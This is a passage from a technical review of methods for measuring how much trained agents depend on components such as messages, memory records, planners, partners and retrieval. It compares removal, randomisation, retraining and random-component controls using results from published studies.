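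They found a clearer case of harmful outputs by connecting agents from different pairs. Each pair had invented its own code. A first message from the usual partner raised the receiver's probability of the correct state from 0.334 under silence to 0.803. Across 90 combinations of senders and receivers from different pairs, the average gain was 0.001. Over whole episodes, communication lowered performance in 51 of the 90 combinations. This is not quite a randomisation test, because a message from another pair's sender still depends on that sender's state, and a receiver can misread it the same way every time.

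### Language-model agents that reuse their experience

The largest study of this kind, *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested agents that improve by keeping written records of earlier tasks while the underlying language model stays fixed. It tested four frameworks for such agents with 13 language models in nine environments, which covered factual questions, mathematics, household tasks in a text-based simulator, and websites.

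The records came in two forms. Raw experience records every observation and action from an earlier attempt. Condensed experience is general advice drawn from such attempts, such as checking an exact name when search results are ambiguous. ExpeL collects both kinds in advance and then leaves them unchanged. Dynamic Cheatsheet also uses both, but adds to them as it works. ReasoningBank keeps only condensed advice, and G-Memory gives both kinds to a team of agents.

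Besides deleting each kind of record, Zhao and colleagues altered it in several ways:

- **Empty:** the introductory line stays, but nothing follows it.
- **Shuffled:** the steps of a raw record appear in random order.
- **Corrupted:** error markers replace some of the words in the advice.
- **Irrelevant:** a raw record from an unrelated task, or a general remark such as one about literary genres, takes the place of the original.
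- **Filler:** strings of symbols replace the advice.

Emptying and irrelevant replacement applied to both kinds of record. Shuffling applied only to raw records, and corruption and filler only to condensed ones.

Success on the household tasks depended heavily on raw records. With the model Qwen3-235B-A22B, the G-Memory team succeeded on 78.4% of the 134 tasks. Replacing its human-selected raw records with irrelevant ones cut that to 47.8%, or 41 fewer tasks, whereas replacing its condensed advice with filler cut it to 77.6%, or one fewer task. With GPT-5.2, shuffling the steps in the records that the team had collected itself reduced success from 75.4% to 47.0%, so the order of the steps was part of what made the records useful.

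When ReasoningBank was tested with Gemini-2.5-Flash, removing the condensed advice lowered success on all four kinds of website task. Corrupting the advice, making it irrelevant or replacing it with filler barely lowered success, and sometimes raised it slightly. By the equation above, the content effect was close to zero, and the presence effect accounted for nearly all of the drop from removal. An experimenter who ran only the removal test would have concluded that the agent was benefiting from its accumulated lessons. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the presence of a block of text, or its style, may account for the gain.

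On some tasks neither kind of record made much difference. Zhao and colleagues gave ExpeL 100 questions each from 2WikiMultiHopQA and Musique, two collections whose questions require combining several facts. The figures are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Records | 2Wiki, Qwen3-32B | Musique, Qwen3-32B | 2Wiki, Qwen3-14B | Musique, Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
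| Raw, empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
| Raw, shuffled | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Raw, irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Condensed, empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Condensed, corrupted | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Condensed, irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Condensed, filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models answer from what they already know. That is plausible, but 100 questions are too few to establish it. If the two sets of answers were independent, the 95% interval for a difference between two of these percentages would be about ±14 points. Using the same questions throughout probably narrows the interval, but a real loss of five points could easily go unnoticed.

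The replacements for condensed advice were also rather mild. In the published example of corruption, most of the advice remains readable around the error markers, so an agent could still follow it. The irrelevant remarks contain nothing that an agent could act on. Advice from a different task would be a harder test, because it could mislead the agent.

An agent can also rely on a component even when its success rate doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues examined website tasks that ReasoningBank solved without the advice but failed with it. With the two smaller Qwen3 models, the most common cause was distraction from the goal, which accounted for 61% to 87% of failures, depending on the model and the kind of task. With Gemini-2.5-Flash, the failures were more evenly spread among distraction, wrong assumptions about a page and premature conclusions.

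In one case, a user asked what refund to expect for a cancelled order. The agent recalled advice not to open an order's details if the total was already visible, and reported $2,126.32 for the wrong order. Without the advice, it opened the details and correctly answered $365.42.

That agent clearly used the content of its notes. If good advice makes an agent succeed at about as many tasks as bad advice makes it fail, scrambling the advice does not change the average success rate. The measured content effect is then zero, even for an agent that reads its notes closely. Comparing results task by task, or examining the agent's actions instead of its success rate, would reveal the dependence.

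### Causal influence of communication

In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure based on actions. They distinguish positive signalling, where an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Only positive listening shows that the receiver depends on the channel.

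Their measure, the causal influence of communication, starts by freezing one situation. The experimenter feeds the listener each possible message m in turn and records the probability p(a | m) of each action a. If p(m) is the weight given to each message, the listener's overall probability of an action is p(a) = Σ p(m) p(a | m), summed over messages. The influence in that situation is

Σ p(m) p(a | m) log [p(a | m) / p(a)],

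summed over messages and actions. The experimenter then averages this over many situations.

Suppose the agent behind the two doors receives "left" and "right" with equal probability. If it always follows the signal, p(a | m) is 1 for the door named and p(a) is 0.5 for each door, so the influence is log 2, or about 0.69. If it ignores the signal and always looks for itself, p(a | m) equals p(a), so the influence is zero.

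Holding the situation fixed matters because a listener may respond to the same message in opposite ways in different situations. For example, a game might require the listener to copy its partner's announced action in half of the rounds and do the opposite in the other half. Across all rounds, each message precedes each action equally often, so the measured correlation is zero, even though the message fully determines the action within any single round.

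The choice of weights also affects the measured influence. Lowe and colleagues weight each message by the probability that the sender would send it in that situation. If the sender always sends the same message there, that message gets all the weight, p(a) equals p(a | m), and the influence is zero even if the listener would have followed any other message. Equal weights avoid this problem, but they include messages that the sender would never send in that situation.

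Lowe and colleagues applied the measure to pairs of agents that exchanged messages before choosing actions in games with random payoffs. One agent's messages clearly predicted its own next action, which looked like communication. But the listener's influence score was within 2% of the no-effect value in 89.3% of cases in the smallest games and 99.9% in the largest. When messages have no effect, the published score equals the logarithm of the number of messages instead of zero. For the smallest games, that baseline is 1.386 and the average score was 1.408, so the average influence was only 0.022.

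The correlation arose because each agent chose its message and its action from the same internal features. It nearly vanished when agents used separate networks for the two choices, and it persisted in agents trained with scrambled messages.

Lowe and colleagues recommend such causal measures over silencing the channel, to avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs. However, their measure detects a change in the next action but not whether the change improved the return, and it misses effects that appear several steps later. A listener could react strongly to every message yet earn the same return without the messages, so the randomisation test is still needed to measure how much performance depends on the channel.

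### Components that act in the world

A planner or a memory affects the task only through the agent, but a helper robot moves objects itself. Its random actions can therefore do harm that an absent robot could not.

Suppose a robot and a helper deliver ten crates together, and the robot alone delivers six. If the helper moves at random, it blocks aisles and knocks over stacks, and only two crates arrive. The randomisation drop is eight crates, but the helper's work was worth only four. The other four are lost to the random helper's interference, which appears in the equation as a presence effect of 2 − 6 = −4. The first bracket therefore no longer isolates the loss of information, or even the loss of help.

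Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimated each agent's Shapley value and compared three ways of simulating a missing team member: having it act at random, do nothing, or take the actions of a randomly chosen teammate. One of their tasks was Harvest, a game in which six agents gather apples from trees that stop producing if stripped completely.

The three methods gave similar rankings of the agents but different values. The values from doing nothing and copying a teammate differed by 73.1 reward units on average, while those from random actions and copying differed by 20.5. The whole team earned about 450 units. Heuillet and colleagues attribute the larger gap to the damage done by agents that keep moving, such as killing trees, and prefer inaction as the more faithful substitute.

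Substitutes that moved lowered the Shapley values, although the warehouse example might suggest the opposite. A Shapley calculation also measures an agent's contribution to teams in which substitutes have replaced other agents. If those substitutes kill trees, the agent has fewer apples to gather and seems to contribute less. Random actions can therefore raise or lower an agent's measured importance, depending on how many agents act at random.

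The argument for using inaction depends mainly on this reasoning, because the study did not compare all three methods with true absence for every agent. In the one direct check, the sixth agent's estimated contribution was close to zero when inaction stood in for absence, and removing that agent from the game left the team's reward at about 450.

Making an agent idle still differs from removing it, because an idle robot in a doorway blocks it and an idle player may draw opponents away from its teammates. Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL*, limit this effect by making an agent idle for only one step at a time. They copy the simulator at each step, run the copy with one agent doing nothing, and average the difference in immediate reward. This needs one extra copy per agent, whereas the number of teams needed for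 an exact Shapley calculation grows exponentially with the number of agents. But a one-step comparison misses the value of actions that are rewarded later. A robot carrying a shelf across the warehouse receives no reward until it delivers the shelf, so making it idle halfway there appears to have no effect.

If the helper's actions are replayed from another episode, it moves in its usual way, but it reaches for crates that are not there and cannot step aside for its partner. Part of the drop in performance will therefore still come from damage the helper does. When the simulator allows it, the cleanest design also includes runs with the helper removed, so that the experimenter can report lost help and added damage separately.

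In teams of language-model agents, removing the coordinator may be impossible because the team cannot run without one. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, compared removing an agent with switching its model from GPT-5.4 to GPT-OSS-120B. They measured how evenly importance was spread over the team, on a scale where 1 means perfectly even. On a Minecraft-based planning task, teams with a coordinator scored 0.580 under removal and 0.929 under replacement. Removal made a few agents look all-important because the team's structure depended on them. Replacement kept every role filled, so it measured how much the choice of model mattered.

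Lu and colleagues also tested a lower-compute alternative in which a language model predicts how the team would have done without a given agent. On the planning task, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the real team failed.

### Scoring agents by the damage of random actions

*Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes EMAI, a method that counts an agent as important at a given moment if the team's reward changes greatly when that agent acts at random. Trying every combination of agents and moments would take far too long, so EMAI trains a second set of agents to find the unimportant ones.

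Each of these masking agents watches one member of the original team and decides at every step whether to replace that member's action with a random one. Training rewards the masking agents for making as many replacements as possible while keeping the team's return close to its normal value, which Chen and colleagues estimate from 500 episodes. The masking agents therefore learn to replace actions that have little effect on the return. A low probability of replacement means that the team member's action matters at that step.

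Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven StarCraft, football and navigation tasks. At every step they randomised the action of the agent that EMAI rated most important, measured the change in reward, and divided it by the change from randomising an agent picked at random. A ratio above 1 means the method beats chance. EMAI had the highest ratio in every task, ranging from 1.22 to 4.34, while the three other methods had ratios between 0.74 and 2.87.

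This test uses the same intervention as the definition of importance, so it shows that EMAI finds agents whose random actions change the reward, but gives little evidence about which agents' absence would matter. For example, a robot parked beside a fragile stack contributes nothing, but it would score highly if its random movements toppled the stack. The method also takes the absolute change in reward, so an agent would count as important even if acting at random increased the reward.

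A designer deciding which agent to protect against faults or attacks, for example, needs to know the potential damage. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the observations of the agent that EMAI rated most important, the reward in a battle with eight units per side fell by 1.43. It fell by 0.53 when they used the best rival method to choose the agent. The designer would therefore want EMAI's ranking.

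### Impossible combinations of inputs

An agent may be familiar with each scrambled output but not with its combination with the agent's other inputs. For example, a replayed map may show a corridor ahead while the camera shows a wall. Hooker and Mentch raise the same objection to shuffling the inputs of prediction models, and their simulations show how much shuffling can distort the results.

In one simulation, ten inputs had known effects on the outcome, and two of them were strongly correlated. With random forests and neural networks, shuffling one input at a time ranked the correlated pair above three other inputs with the same true effect, and often above an input whose effect was 20% larger. With simple linear models, the ranking was correct on the same data. The distortion therefore needs both correlated inputs and a flexible model, and an agent with a neural network and several sensors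 usually has both.

In another simulation, one of two correlated inputs had no effect on the outcome. The forest learned this where it had data. But shuffling produced pairs of values far from any training example, and for those pairs the forest's predictions varied with the irrelevant input. An agent could likewise appear to rely on a component that it ignores in every situation it encounters.

*The Trace Is the State*, a paper on teams of language-model agents, offers a way to bound the problem. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) considers what happens when a "do nothing" action replaces an agent's real one and so changes what later agents observe. Let V be the value that a later decision-maker expects, given its observation. The resulting bias in V is at most

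(largest V − smallest V) × TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the intervention changes the distribution of observations. It is 0 if the distribution stays the same and 1 if the old and new observations never coincide. An agent whose messages reach no one has a TV of 0 and therefore causes no bias.

The same inequality holds for any two distributions, so it also applies to randomisation. In the two-door task, the blank never occurs normally, so TV is 1 and the bound allows any error. With coin flips, the agent still sees "left" half the time and "right" half the time, so TV is 0 and none of the 0.5 drop can come from unfamiliar inputs. If the agent also had a camera, the calculation would have to cover signals and images together, and the scrambled pairs could be far from anything in training.

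One reply to the objection is conditional scrambling. For an agent, this means replaying the component's outputs from moments when the agent's other observations were the same or nearly the same. This is practical on a small grid but difficult with camera images, which almost never repeat.

This method can miss reliance on a component because, as Borgonovo and colleagues note, it captures only what the other inputs do not supply. Suppose a map and a camera always agree, and the agent reads only the map. Matching on the camera image leaves the map unchanged, so the measured drop is zero, even though the agent could not find its way if the map failed.

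Another option is to run the ordinary shuffling test and check how unfamiliar its inputs were. *TRIP* (Foote and Krizanc, 2025) does this for random forests by measuring the distance from each shuffled case to the training examples behind the forest's prediction. It adds an input of pure noise as a benchmark, since shuffling noise cannot create an impossible combination. If shuffling the input of interest produces significantly larger distances than shuffling the noise, that input's importance score is suspect. The check reliably picked out strongly correlated inputs in small simulated datasets but lost its power as the number of inputs grew, because distances become less informative in many dimensions. An agent's observations often have thousands of dimensions, so the check would need a compressed description of them first.

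Contradictory inputs that could not occur in training may still occur in use if the component fails. For example, a broken map can show a corridor where there is a wall, and an operator may want to know what the agent would do. Randomising the component's outputs can help answer this, provided that the randomised outputs resemble the faults that are likely to occur.

One of Hooker and Mentch's recommendations is to refit the model, which removes the extrapolation because the new model is evaluated only on the kinds of input it was fitted on. Foote and Krizanc point out that repeated refitting can take a prohibitive amount of computation, and for an agent each refit is a full training run. The result is then evidence about whether a retrained agent can do without the component, instead of whether the original agent relies on it.

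## Retraining the agent without the component

For the retraining baseline, J(off, off), a new agent starts from random weights, trains without the component, and then runs without it on the same test episodes as the original agent. The new agent has never received the component's outputs, so it has not learned to rely on them. Its average return estimates what the learning method achieves when it can adapt to the component's absence.

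Like Fisher and colleagues' algorithm reliance, the gap J(on, on) − J(off, off) compares two separately trained agents. It therefore measures replaceability and not the first agent's reliance. It has two parts:

J(on, on) − J(off, off) = [J(on, on) − J(on, off)] + [J(on, off) − J(off, off)].

The first bracket is the removal drop, and the second is the lasting effect of training with the component. In the two-door task, 0.2 = 1.0 + (0 − 0.8). The second bracket is negative because training with the helper left the agent with a habit of waiting, which earns less than what a fresh agent learns to do. If a component helps an agent learn and then becomes unnecessary, the first bracket is near zero and the second is large and positive.

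### A planner that matters mostly in training

MuZero comes close to that opposite pattern. It combines a policy network, which proposes moves, with a learned model that predicts their consequences. Before each move, it runs a search of many simulations. Each simulation follows a promising line of imagined play, adds one step, and estimates how good the result is. The search then favours the moves it explored most often.

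Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated three uses of this search. During training, the policy network learns to imitate the search's preferences. The search also chooses the agent's moves during training, which determines the situations the agent learns from. After training, the search still chooses the moves. The researchers built five variants that differ in these uses and tested them on eight tasks with ten seeds each. They scaled the scores so that an untrained network gets 0 and the full agent gets 100.

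| Variant | Search behind the learning targets | Search chooses moves in training | Search chooses moves in use | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-Step | One step ahead | No | No | 46.7 |
| Learn | Full | No | No | 68.5 |
| Data | One step ahead | Yes | No | 66.7 |
| Learn+Data | Full | Yes | No | 90.3 |
| Learn+Data+Eval (full agent) | Full | Yes | Yes | 100 |

Learn+Data and the full agent train in the same way and differ only in whether they use the planner after training, so they give J(on, off) and J(on, on). One-Step is the closest available match to J(off, off). The 53.3-point gap between the full agent and One-Step splits into a removal drop of 9.7 and a training benefit of 43.6, so roughly four fifths of the planner's contribution comes through learning. The split is approximate because differences between medians need not equal the median difference. One-Step still looks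 one step ahead when it computes its targets, so the experiment compares a lot of planning with a little, and the gap to an agent with no planning could be larger.

Hamrick and colleagues also tested saved copies of the trained agents with search removed. These scored 7.4 points lower than with the usual search. This figure excludes Go, which is one reason it is smaller than 9.7. With 625 simulations per move, far more than in training, the agents also scored below their normal level, by a median of 4.7 points, possibly because errors in the learned model build up.

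The medians conceal large differences between tasks:

| Task | Learn | Data | Learn+Data | Drop without search in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (swinging up a double pendulum) | −0.1 | 27.7 | 32.6 | 67.4 |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8 | 34.5 | 55.5 | 44.5 |
| Humanoid (standing up) | 77.3 | 86.2 | 87.7 | 12.3 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) | 69.4 | 0.0 | 88.1 | 11.9 |
| Ms. Pacman | 46.0 | 57.7 | 92.5 | 7.5 |
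| Cheetah (running) | 88.8 | 75.7 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| Minipacman | 67.6 | 104.9 | 96.8 | 3.2 |
| Hero | 91.9 | 109.4 | 100.3 | −0.3 |

Acrobot and Go are clear exceptions. When the trained agent acted without search, the median Acrobot score fell from 620 to 203, and the share of Go games won against a strong amateur program fell from 72% to 40%. In Sokoban, the two uses of search in training had very different effects. An agent that used search only to choose moves in training did no better than an untrained network, whereas one that used it only to supply the targets reached 69.4. A conclusion about the planner based on a single game would therefore depend heavily on which game was tested.

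The answer also depends on what replaces the planner. Looking just two steps ahead during training was enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go, so a simpler search can replace much of the full one. But performance collapsed when the researchers gave the trained agents a breadth-first search that ignores the policy network's suggestions. In Sokoban, it fell well below that of the policy network acting alone. The agents' estimates of how good a situation is were apparently unreliable for moves they rarely made, and the breadth-first search relied on those estimates.

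### When the new agent finds a substitute

A small replaceability gap for a planner does not show that the task requires no planning, because the new agent may learn to plan inside its own network. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found that a Sokoban agent had learned to do this. The agent had no planner and no explicit model of the game, only a recurrent network that ran three rounds of computation before each move.

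Simple classifiers trained on the network's internal activity could predict, for each square of the board, whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which the network extended from both ends and revised when a route proved impossible. Altering this internal activity changed what the agent did, so the plans influenced its moves. A designer could therefore leave out a separate planner for this task and still get an agent that plans.

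Retrained models also learn to use substitutes for missing inputs. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) introduced remove-and-retrain, or ROAR, to judge methods that rank the pixels of an image by their importance to a classifier. ROAR replaces the top-ranked pixels of every training and test image with the average colour, trains new classifiers from scratch on the altered images, and measures their accuracy. Accuracy should fall faster under a better ranking as more pixels are replaced.

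As a control, the researchers replaced 90% of the pixels at random. The accuracy of a classifier trained on intact images fell from 76.68% to 0.5% on the altered ones, a loss of 76.2 points. Classifiers retrained on altered images reached 63.53%, which is 13.2 points below the original accuracy.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues warn from this result that a large loss without retraining may come from unfamiliar images rather than missing information. But the original classifier may also have used the missing pixels, while the retrained ones learned to get more out of the pixels that remained. Comparing the two accuracies cannot show which explanation is right, because retraining both removes the unfamiliarity and changes which information the classifier uses.

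Their own artificial example illustrates the second explanation. Each case has 16 inputs, generated as

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10,

where the sign of z is the answer, η is a disturbance shared by all the inputs, and ε is separate noise in each. The vector a is zero except in its first four entries, so only four inputs contain any trace of z. When the researchers removed the other twelve first, the original linear model's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained models showed no loss until the informative four began to go. They conclude that testing without retraining wrongly makes uninformative inputs look important.

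The formula suggests that the original model did rely on those twelve inputs. They carry no information about z, but they do carry information about the disturbance η, which a fitted model can use to subtract η from the four informative inputs. Blanking the twelve prevents this correction. A retrained model can instead estimate η by comparing the four informative inputs with one another. The loss without retraining therefore fairly measures how much the original model relied on the twelve inputs, and the absence of loss after retraining fairly measures their replaceability.

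For a linear model, Hooker and Mentch give the size of this substitution. Leaving out input j and refitting raises the total squared error by approximately

β_j² Σ δ_ij²,

where β_j is the input's weight in the full model and δ_ij is the part of its value in case i that the other inputs cannot predict. If the input has a correlation of 0.9 with one other input and none with the rest, the unpredictable part makes up 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its variance. The refitted model then loses only 19% as much as it would if the input were independent of the others. An agent's map could likewise seem nearly worthless under retraining because a camera supplies most of the same information.

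Retraining without the map and the camera together would expose this, and Hooker and Mentch recommend the equivalent for pairs of inputs. ROAR removes pixels in stages because accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant inputs is gone. However, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR persistently favours blurry importance maps when used to score importance rankings.

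### A robot that cannot ask questions

Sometimes no substitute for the component exists. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ask-to-Act, a task in which a simulated household robot receives an ambiguous request, such as to bring "the cup" when the house contains several. The robot can explore and ask yes-or-no questions about an object's appearance, location or size. The researchers trained its policy, a small language model that also processes images, with reinforcement learning for 50 million steps. A larger language model supplied rewards for useful questions and for completed parts of the task.

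To test whether the robot needed to ask questions, the researchers trained a second policy with the same design that could not ask any. They also built a baseline that picked an object of the right kind at random from the simulator's list and delivered it with a perfect planner.

| Agent | Success in new homes | Success with new kinds of ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and used with questions | 89.8% | 65.2% |
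| Trained and used without questions | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| Random choice, perfect delivery | 37.3% | 23.7% |

If nothing in the request or the house indicates which cup the user wants, a silent robot can only guess. The random baseline also guesses but makes no other mistakes, so its score is close to the best that any silent policy could achieve. The silent policy came within four points of that score, so longer training could hardly have closed the 56-point gap unless the user's choices followed a pattern that the policy could learn.

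The gap also depends on how well the full agent has learned to use the component. Ramrakhya and colleagues trained another policy that could ask questions but received rewards only for completing parts of the task. It asked 3.8 times as many questions as necessary and succeeded in 34.9% of tasks in new homes. The silent policy did only 1.2 points worse in new homes and 5.9 points better with new kinds of ambiguity. An experimenter with only these two policies could have concluded that asking questions was useless.

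### Partners present only in use

In Ask-to-Act, the two agents differed in both training and use. *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) varied training and use separately for a different component, a partner. Its method, AT-GRPO, trains teams of language models by sampling several outputs from the same agent at the same turn and reinforcing those that score above the group's average. In one task, a team had to find a path across a 10 × 10 grid. One agent used tools, for instance by writing a search program, while the other checked the result and issued the moves.

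With a language model of 1.7 billion parameters, the success rates were:

| Training | Use | Success |
|---|---|---|
| None | One agent alone | 5.0% |
| Each agent alone | Each alone | 11.0% and 14.5% |
| Each agent alone | Together | 16.0% |
| Together | Together | 96.0% |
| Together | Together, with roles swapped | 6.0% |

If the partner is the component, the third row is J(off, on), in which agents are trained alone and tested with a partner. This condition is seldom used as a control, but it is the informative comparison here. Adding a partner after training improved on the better individual by only 1.5 points, whereas having the partner throughout raised success to 96%, so nearly all the benefit came from learning to work together. The swapped-roles result shows that the trained agents had specialised, but not that the task requires two specialists.

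Zhao, Hu and colleagues conclude that training in a team is essential, but their results with a larger model of 8 billion parameters weaken that conclusion. On the same task, a single untrained agent succeeded 12% of the time, a single trained agent 47%, an untrained pair 71%, and a pair trained together 96%. The larger model could make good use of a partner without joint training, and adding a partner improved its success rate more than training it alone did. How well training alone could replace a partner also varied with the task. In one coding test, the smaller model reached 17.0% after training alone and 18.6% as part of a trained pair of specialists.

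The grid result is also harder to interpret because the single agent in the main comparison only issues moves, so removing the partner also removes the partner's tools. The agents trained alone provide a partial check, because one of them had the tool-using role and still reached only 11.0%.

### Giving both agents the same resources

A component usually comes with extra parameters, computation or data. An agent retrained without the component may do worse because it lacks these, even if what the component computes is useless.

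In *Retrieval Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Goyal, Friesen and colleagues (2022) added a retrieval network to an agent that plays Atari games, so that it could look up relevant parts of its past experience. This raised the average score, measured relative to human players, by 11.3% over the original agent. To test whether the larger network explained the gain, they trained a version that kept a retrieval network but had no access to the stored experience. The comparison indicated that the gain came from the retrieved information and not simply from the added parameters and computation.

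The researchers also changed the type of network that updates the retrieval state, so the control was not perfectly matched. They ran the main comparison on the ten games in which retrieval had helped most, with three seeds per game. This selection favours games in which the full agent was lucky, which exaggerates its lead over every alternative. Rerunning the full agent with fresh seeds would remove this bias. They also repeated the comparison on the five games in which retrieval had done worst.

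Their other experiments show that an agent's ability to do without the component can depend on how much its own network has to learn. In a simulated robot experiment, agents with and without retrieval performed identically when they had to learn 10 tasks at once, but the retrieval agent learned much more effectively with 20 or 30. A larger network without retrieval would be a natural control, because it could store more in its own weights.

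More data did not close the gap between the baseline and the retrieval agent in BabyAI, a set of 40 navigation tasks. With 50,000 recorded attempts per task, the baseline succeeded 32% of the time and the agent that could retrieve from all tasks succeeded 55% of the time. With 200,000, the rates were 45% and 74%. Both agents learned from the same recordings, but only the retrieval agent could consult them while performing a task. Whether that makes the comparison unfair depends on what it is meant to test, since the component's function is to provide that access.

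Computation is harder to equalise. Each simulation in MuZero's search runs the learned model once, so choosing a move with 50 simulations takes roughly fifty times as much network computation as taking one directly from the policy. Hamrick and colleagues compared their variants after the same number of learning steps, so the variants with more search used far more computation. The baseline could instead use the saved computation for more training or a larger network. Matching environment steps makes sense for a physical robot, because time in the world is usually the scarce resource, but matching computation may be fairer for a game that runs in a fast simulator. Reporting both comparisons would let a designer choose the more relevant one.

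In teams of language models, extra computation means extra text. Zhao, Hu and colleagues gave single and paired agents the same observations and rewards, but a pair produces two outputs per turn while a single agent produces one. On coding and mathematics tasks, they also let a single agent revise its own answer over several turns. This did not improve the results and sometimes made them slightly worse, so additional attempts alone did not explain the pairs' advantage on those tasks.

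Tuning effort is easy to overlook because it seldom appears in a table of results. Suppose a component is useless, and that the agents with and without it score equally well on average across possible settings, with a standard deviation of s. If an experimenter tries 20 random settings for the full agent and keeps the best, its expected score is about 1.87s above the average. If the baseline simply inherits those settings, its expected score is 1.87ρs above the average, where ρ is the correlation between the two agents' scores across settings and the scores follow a normal distribution. The useless component then appears to be worth

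1.87 × (1 − ρ) × s.

With ρ = 0.5, that is almost a full standard deviation. Tuning both agents with the same number of trials removes this bias. Hamrick and colleagues tuned MuZero with its search intact and reused those settings for the reduced variants, so their 53-point gap may partly reflect settings that suited the full agent better.

### Continuing to train the original agent

Instead of training a new agent, an experimenter can switch off the component in the trained agent and let the agent keep learning. The agent's return starts at J(on, off) and changes as the agent adapts. This tests whether and how quickly the agent can recover, which an operator needs to know if a component fails permanently. It doesn't show whether a new agent could manage without the component, because the original agent keeps everything it learned while the component was there.

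An agent trained with a planner may have learned a strategy that it would never have found alone but can easily maintain without the planner. If the Learn+Data version of MuZero kept its score of 90.3 points during further training with only one-step targets, the planner would have been necessary for finding a good policy but not for keeping it. If the score fell towards 46.7, the agent would also need the planner to keep learning well.

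The agent's earlier training can also slow its retraining, because an agent that has converged usually explores little. Suppose that when the signal is blank, the agent in the two-door example checks for the reward in 1% of episodes and waits in the rest. It will need 100 episodes on average to check once, whereas a new agent that opens, checks or waits with equal probability will need three. Both may eventually earn 0.8, but after 50 episodes the original agent would probably still be earning almost nothing.

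The comparison also depends on how long each agent trains. If an agent trains for N steps with the component and then M steps without it, comparing it with a new agent trained for M steps without the component shows whether the earlier training saved time. Training the new agent for N + M steps instead shows whether the earlier training led to a better final result than the same total amount of training without the component.

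Neuroscientists have found the same distinctions in animals. In *Motor Cortex Is Required for Learning but Not for Executing a Motor Skill*, Kawai, Markman and colleagues (2015) trained rats to produce precisely timed movements and found that they needed the motor cortex to learn the skill but not to perform it afterwards. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) silenced two pathways into the striatum, a deeper brain region. Silencing the pathway from the motor cortex after learning had no effect, but silencing the one from the thalamus disrupted the skill and prevented the rats from relearning it. A brain can also readjust after it loses an area, so sudden silencing may disrupt a skill that the animal would later recover. An artificial agent with fixed weights cannot readjust them, so a removal test corresponds to the moment just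 after the silencing, and only further training can show whether the loss is permanent.

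## Training the agent with a random component in place of the real one

An agent retrained without the component lacks its information, the resources that come with it, the variability that its outputs add to the agent's behaviour and, with some components, a source of training signal. Random-component training removes only the information, to isolate its value. The agent trains from the start with a substitute that produces the same kind of output at the same moments, but the output doesn't depend on the situation.

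Medical trials use placebos for the same reason. Patients who take a drug also receive attention and expect to improve, so comparing them with untreated patients does not isolate the drug's effect. Adding a placebo group splits the difference, and the same split works for agents:

J(on, on) − J(off, off) = [J(on, on) − J(random, random)] + [J(random, random) − J(off, off)].

The first bracket is the value of the component's information to the learning method, and the second is the value of everything else that comes with the component.

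That second amount can be large. Suppose a guard robot watches one of two doors, and a thief who has studied its habits uses the other. If the robot always makes the same choice in the same situation, it never catches the thief, so J(off, off) = 0. With a coin-flip signal as an extra input, the robot can learn to choose a door according to the coin flip, and J(random, random) = 0.5. If a component that forecasts the thief's move gives J(on, on) = 0.9, the forecasts add 0.4 and the remaining 0.5 comes from being unpredictable. A culture of living neurons that plays the video game Doom might also help only by adding variability, which is a reason to compare its spikes with random ones.

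The randomisation test applies the same noise to an agent that learned to rely on the component, which is why J(on, random) is 0.5 in the two-door task and J(random, random) is 0.8. J(on, random) is relevant to an operator whose component might fail, and J(random, random) is relevant to a designer who wants to know why the component helps. An agent needs time to learn to ignore noise, so a short training run can leave J(random, random) below J(off, off) and make the real component look more useful than it is.

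### Agents trained with scrambled messages

Lowe and colleagues used this control to explain why the agents' messages in their matrix games predicted the senders' own actions but hardly affected the listeners, as measured by the causal influence of communication.

In each round, two agents chose among two, four or eight actions, and a table gave each agent's payoff for every pair of choices. The researchers drew new payoffs every round, and both agents saw the whole table. Before acting, the agents took turns sending one symbol from a set of four, six or ten. Each agent's network had shared hidden layers with separate outputs for the action and the message, and training adjusted both.

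In the scrambled condition, each agent still chose a message, but its partner received a symbol drawn at random from the full set. This happened in every round of training, so no message could affect the partner or the reward. The researchers then measured speaker consistency, the mutual information between an agent's message m and its own action a:

Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

summed over actions and messages. It is zero if the two are unrelated. With two equally common actions, it reaches log 2, or about 0.69, if the message always reveals the action.

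| Training | Consistency, 2×2 games | Consistency, 4×4 | Consistency, 8×8 | Reward, 2×2 | Reward, 4×4 | Reward, 8×8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 | 1.43 | 1.63 | 1.12 |
| Scrambled messages | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
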